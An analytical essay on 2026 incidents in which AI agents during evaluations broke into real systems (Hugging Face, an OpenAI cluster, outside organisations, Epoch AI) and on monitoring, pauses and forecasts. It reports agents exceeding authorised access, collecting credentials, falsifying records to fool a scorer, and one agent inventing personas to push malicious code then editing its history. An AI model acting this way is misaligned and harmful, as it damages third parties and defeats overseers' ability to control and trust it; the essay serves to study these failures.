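Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. METR's account differs a little from OpenAI's. OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, whereas METR thinks learning about the scorer mattered more, because many agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. METR's explanation accounts better for why agents that already had their codes kept going. Neither account suggests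 that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, also concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

METR's evidence is weaker because its investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to study transcripts that were far too long for three people to read. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. METR saw no sign that it lied, but could not rule this out. OpenAI could also redact the report, though METR says any redaction that hid something important to its conclusions was noted.

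The agents' reasoning shows that many knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. Even so, of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it. One hesitated to run unauthorised code, then carried on when another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted "GO". A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Training had given the agents some idea of what was wrong, but for most of them the task and the example of the others outweighed it.

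The incident supports Omohundro's argument about resource acquisition better than his argument about self-preservation. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group, much as he predicted agents would do in pursuit of almost any goal. But some also volunteered for experiments that were likely to wreck their own runs, so that the rest could learn something. That behavior is closer to Bostrom's point that software which exists in many copies may have little reason to protect any one of them.

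At least a fifth of the agents also showed interest in falsifying the record of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent successfully tested this on a small scale. In every case METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. That is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but people relied on the same records to find out what had happened.

### Breaches at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

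After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, across three incidents, in which a Claude model broke into the real systems of outside organisations. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor had left the test computers connected to the internet.

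The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was inside a real company's systems, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.
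- A newer research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That description is reasonable for the third case but generous for the first. Mythos 5's behavior also complicates the debate about artificial scenarios. In the blackmail test, a model behaved better when it thought it was being tested, but Mythos 5 did more harm because it had decided that nothing was real.

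Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and in most of them Claude may never have come across a real target, so this rate isn't the chance that a model will attack a real system when it can.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much higher rate in a much smaller sample. In July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those runs were with Mythos 5, out of its 43 (21%), and one was with GPT-5.6 Sol, out of its 35 (3%).

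In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. AISI had not told the agents to avoid such behaviour, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that the task had no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not determine when the agent understood that its actions were real.

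The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to advertise the new models' power. This is unlikely for the largest incident. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before anybody knew that OpenAI's models were behind it.

### How people stopped the agents

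| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Meant to be blocked; agents found a way out | Meant to be blocked; left open by mistake | Allowed on purpose |
| Known effects | Private data and credentials taken from Hugging Face | Three organisations breached | No real-world harm found |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a later review | AISI's security staff |
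| Delay | OpenAI noticed six days after the last meaningful attack | Up to three months | Three days; contained within about an hour of discovery |

People regained control in every case, though partly by luck. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but thinks something outside the agents probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some noticed they had lost access, and one decided to wait for the service to recover. Others turned to OpenAI's own network and by 19 July had gained full administrator control of a research cluster. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the remaining tests.

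OpenAI could have acted much sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail, and OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests without realising what the agents had been doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, although OpenAI improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

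AISI responded faster, but admits that several cases were close and depended on human vigilance. A maintainer read the malicious code and rejected it, but might have accepted it if the invented colleague had been more convincing or the maintainer more tired.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls these "significant loss of control events", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. His description fits the definition of loss of control that a United Nations scientific panel adopted in September, which is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. For several days OpenAI did not know it needed to stop anything, the failure Norbert Wiener had warned about in 1960. But on Stix and colleagues' proposed scale, the intrusion was probably a *deviation*, the mildest of three degrees, because it did some harm and ordinary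 security teams contained it.

The assumption that developers would isolate powerful AI has therefore proved wrong. Companies sell agents with internet access because customers want it. Even when developers meant to isolate a system, they sometimes failed because the agents found a way out or somebody had left a connection open.

### Pauses and calls for a slower pace

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It also temporarily halted some AI training because of the incidents, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

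OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Later that month it again paused work on its most capable models, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. Press Trust of India traced the second pause to an agent that had got past a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

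These decisions contradict the claim that competition would prevent any pause. OpenAI accepted delays that it describes as costly while its competitors kept releasing models. But each pause followed an embarrassing failure, covered only part of the company's work and, where the length is known, lasted weeks. Nobody has yet tested whether a company would stop for a year or before an incident.

Amodei argued in September that companies should not have to slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that a more capable swarm with similar faults could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The Indian news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first,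 and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. That step is the easiest of the three because a company can admit evaluators without slowing down.

The US government declined to make AI companies slow down. CBS News and the Associated Press reported in late September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI and had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He then signed a voluntary agreement with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. A joint pause would therefore depend on the companies themselves, and the prediction that competition would prevent one has not been disproved.

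### What has happened since October

More incidents have been reported partly because companies now look for them, so the rise in reports is weak evidence that agents are misbehaving more often. In September OpenAI published six reports under a new disclosure framework, including one about an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Parekh writes that by the end of that month, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

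Google's Gemini agents also seem to have attacked a real website during an experiment in October. Trajectory Labs, a research company, asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 of the agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath test, for confidential information. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that Epoch AI then opened a channel for agents to message its staff and received 487 messages in three hours. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents noticed and went back to the real one.

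Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The experiment is a poor guide to ordinary use because the agent was ordered never to stop. But it suggests that blocking an agent once may not be enough when it has been told to persist.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

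Two days earlier, California had sued OpenAI. According to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, the state claims that the company knew its safeguards were inadequate and ignored warnings. It also claims that OpenAI acknowledged, in an internal investigation, at least 80 cases in which agents exceeded their limits. OpenAI rejects the accusations as presented and says the whole industry faces the same risks. No court has yet tested the claims.

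Some suspected incidents turned out to be ordinary faults. In November, disruptions hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority, and the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said a technology contact suspected superintelligence was the cause. IBTimes UK reports that the causes were a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router.

### Traits expected by 2043

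About 650 researchers rated each of the eleven traits in AI Impacts' question. Grace and colleagues report figures for three on which a large majority agreed:

| Trait | Share who called it likely or very likely | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finds unexpected ways to achieve goals | 82.3% | Clear, in all three sets of July incidents |
| Can talk like a human expert on most topics | 81.4% | Arguably present; the incidents did not test it |
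| Frequently behaves in ways that surprise humans | 69.1% | Surprising behaviour is clear; how frequent it is depends on the setting |

Power-seeking was the trait researchers thought least likely. Whether AI has already shown it depends on what counts as power. The July agents took over servers and collected passwords because these might prove useful later, which counts as seeking power in the technical sense that Alexander Turner and colleagues use. The agents did not try to gain lasting influence over people or institutions, so researchers who had that kind of power in mind in 2023 have no reason yet to change their answers.

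Researchers were less confident about honesty. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that some systems in 2043 would be trustworthy in explaining their own actions. Only 20% of respondents thought it more likely than not that, by 2028, users would be able to learn the true reasons for a typical system's choices. The falsified records of July support these doubts, although the agents' written reasoning was honest enough for METR to reconstruct much of what they had done.

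All these forecasts remain open because they concern the systems of 2043, and developers could train a trait out of their models by then. But it seems unlikely that any of the first three traits is impossible for AI, now that at least two have appeared 17 years before that date.

### What the incidents can show about stronger systems

The July agents are poor evidence for a forecast of catastrophe. They were working on hacking tests, many of which were impossible, with important safeguards switched off. A more capable agent might also have realised that its task was broken, or recognised sooner that a target was real, as Anthropic's newest model eventually did. Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three unplanned cases.

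These incidents are equally poor evidence that people will stay in control. Investigators could follow the agents because the agents wrote out their plans, caused an outage and left thousands of messages behind. A more capable system might do none of this. People also learn only of incidents that somebody detects, so even a record of stopping every known agent would not show whether a quieter one had succeeded.

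Safeguards that work today may not be enough. Suppose an agent attacks an outside system in one of every 1,000 runs without safeguards, and in one of every 100,000 with them. A company with ten million agent runs a day would still have 100 attacks a day to catch. Whether people could catch them all depends on how fast monitoring improves and how the agents behave.

Forecasters would learn more from one test repeated on every new model than from a longer list of incidents. OpenAI could give each model the same mix of possible and impossible tasks, with and without its usual safeguards, and publish the share of agents that stop and report an impossible task. If that share rose with each generation, and outside evaluators found the same in ordinary work where the agents had no reason to suspect a test, that would be some evidence that better models are easier to control. If the share fell, OpenAI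 would have a warning before an incident involved another company's servers.
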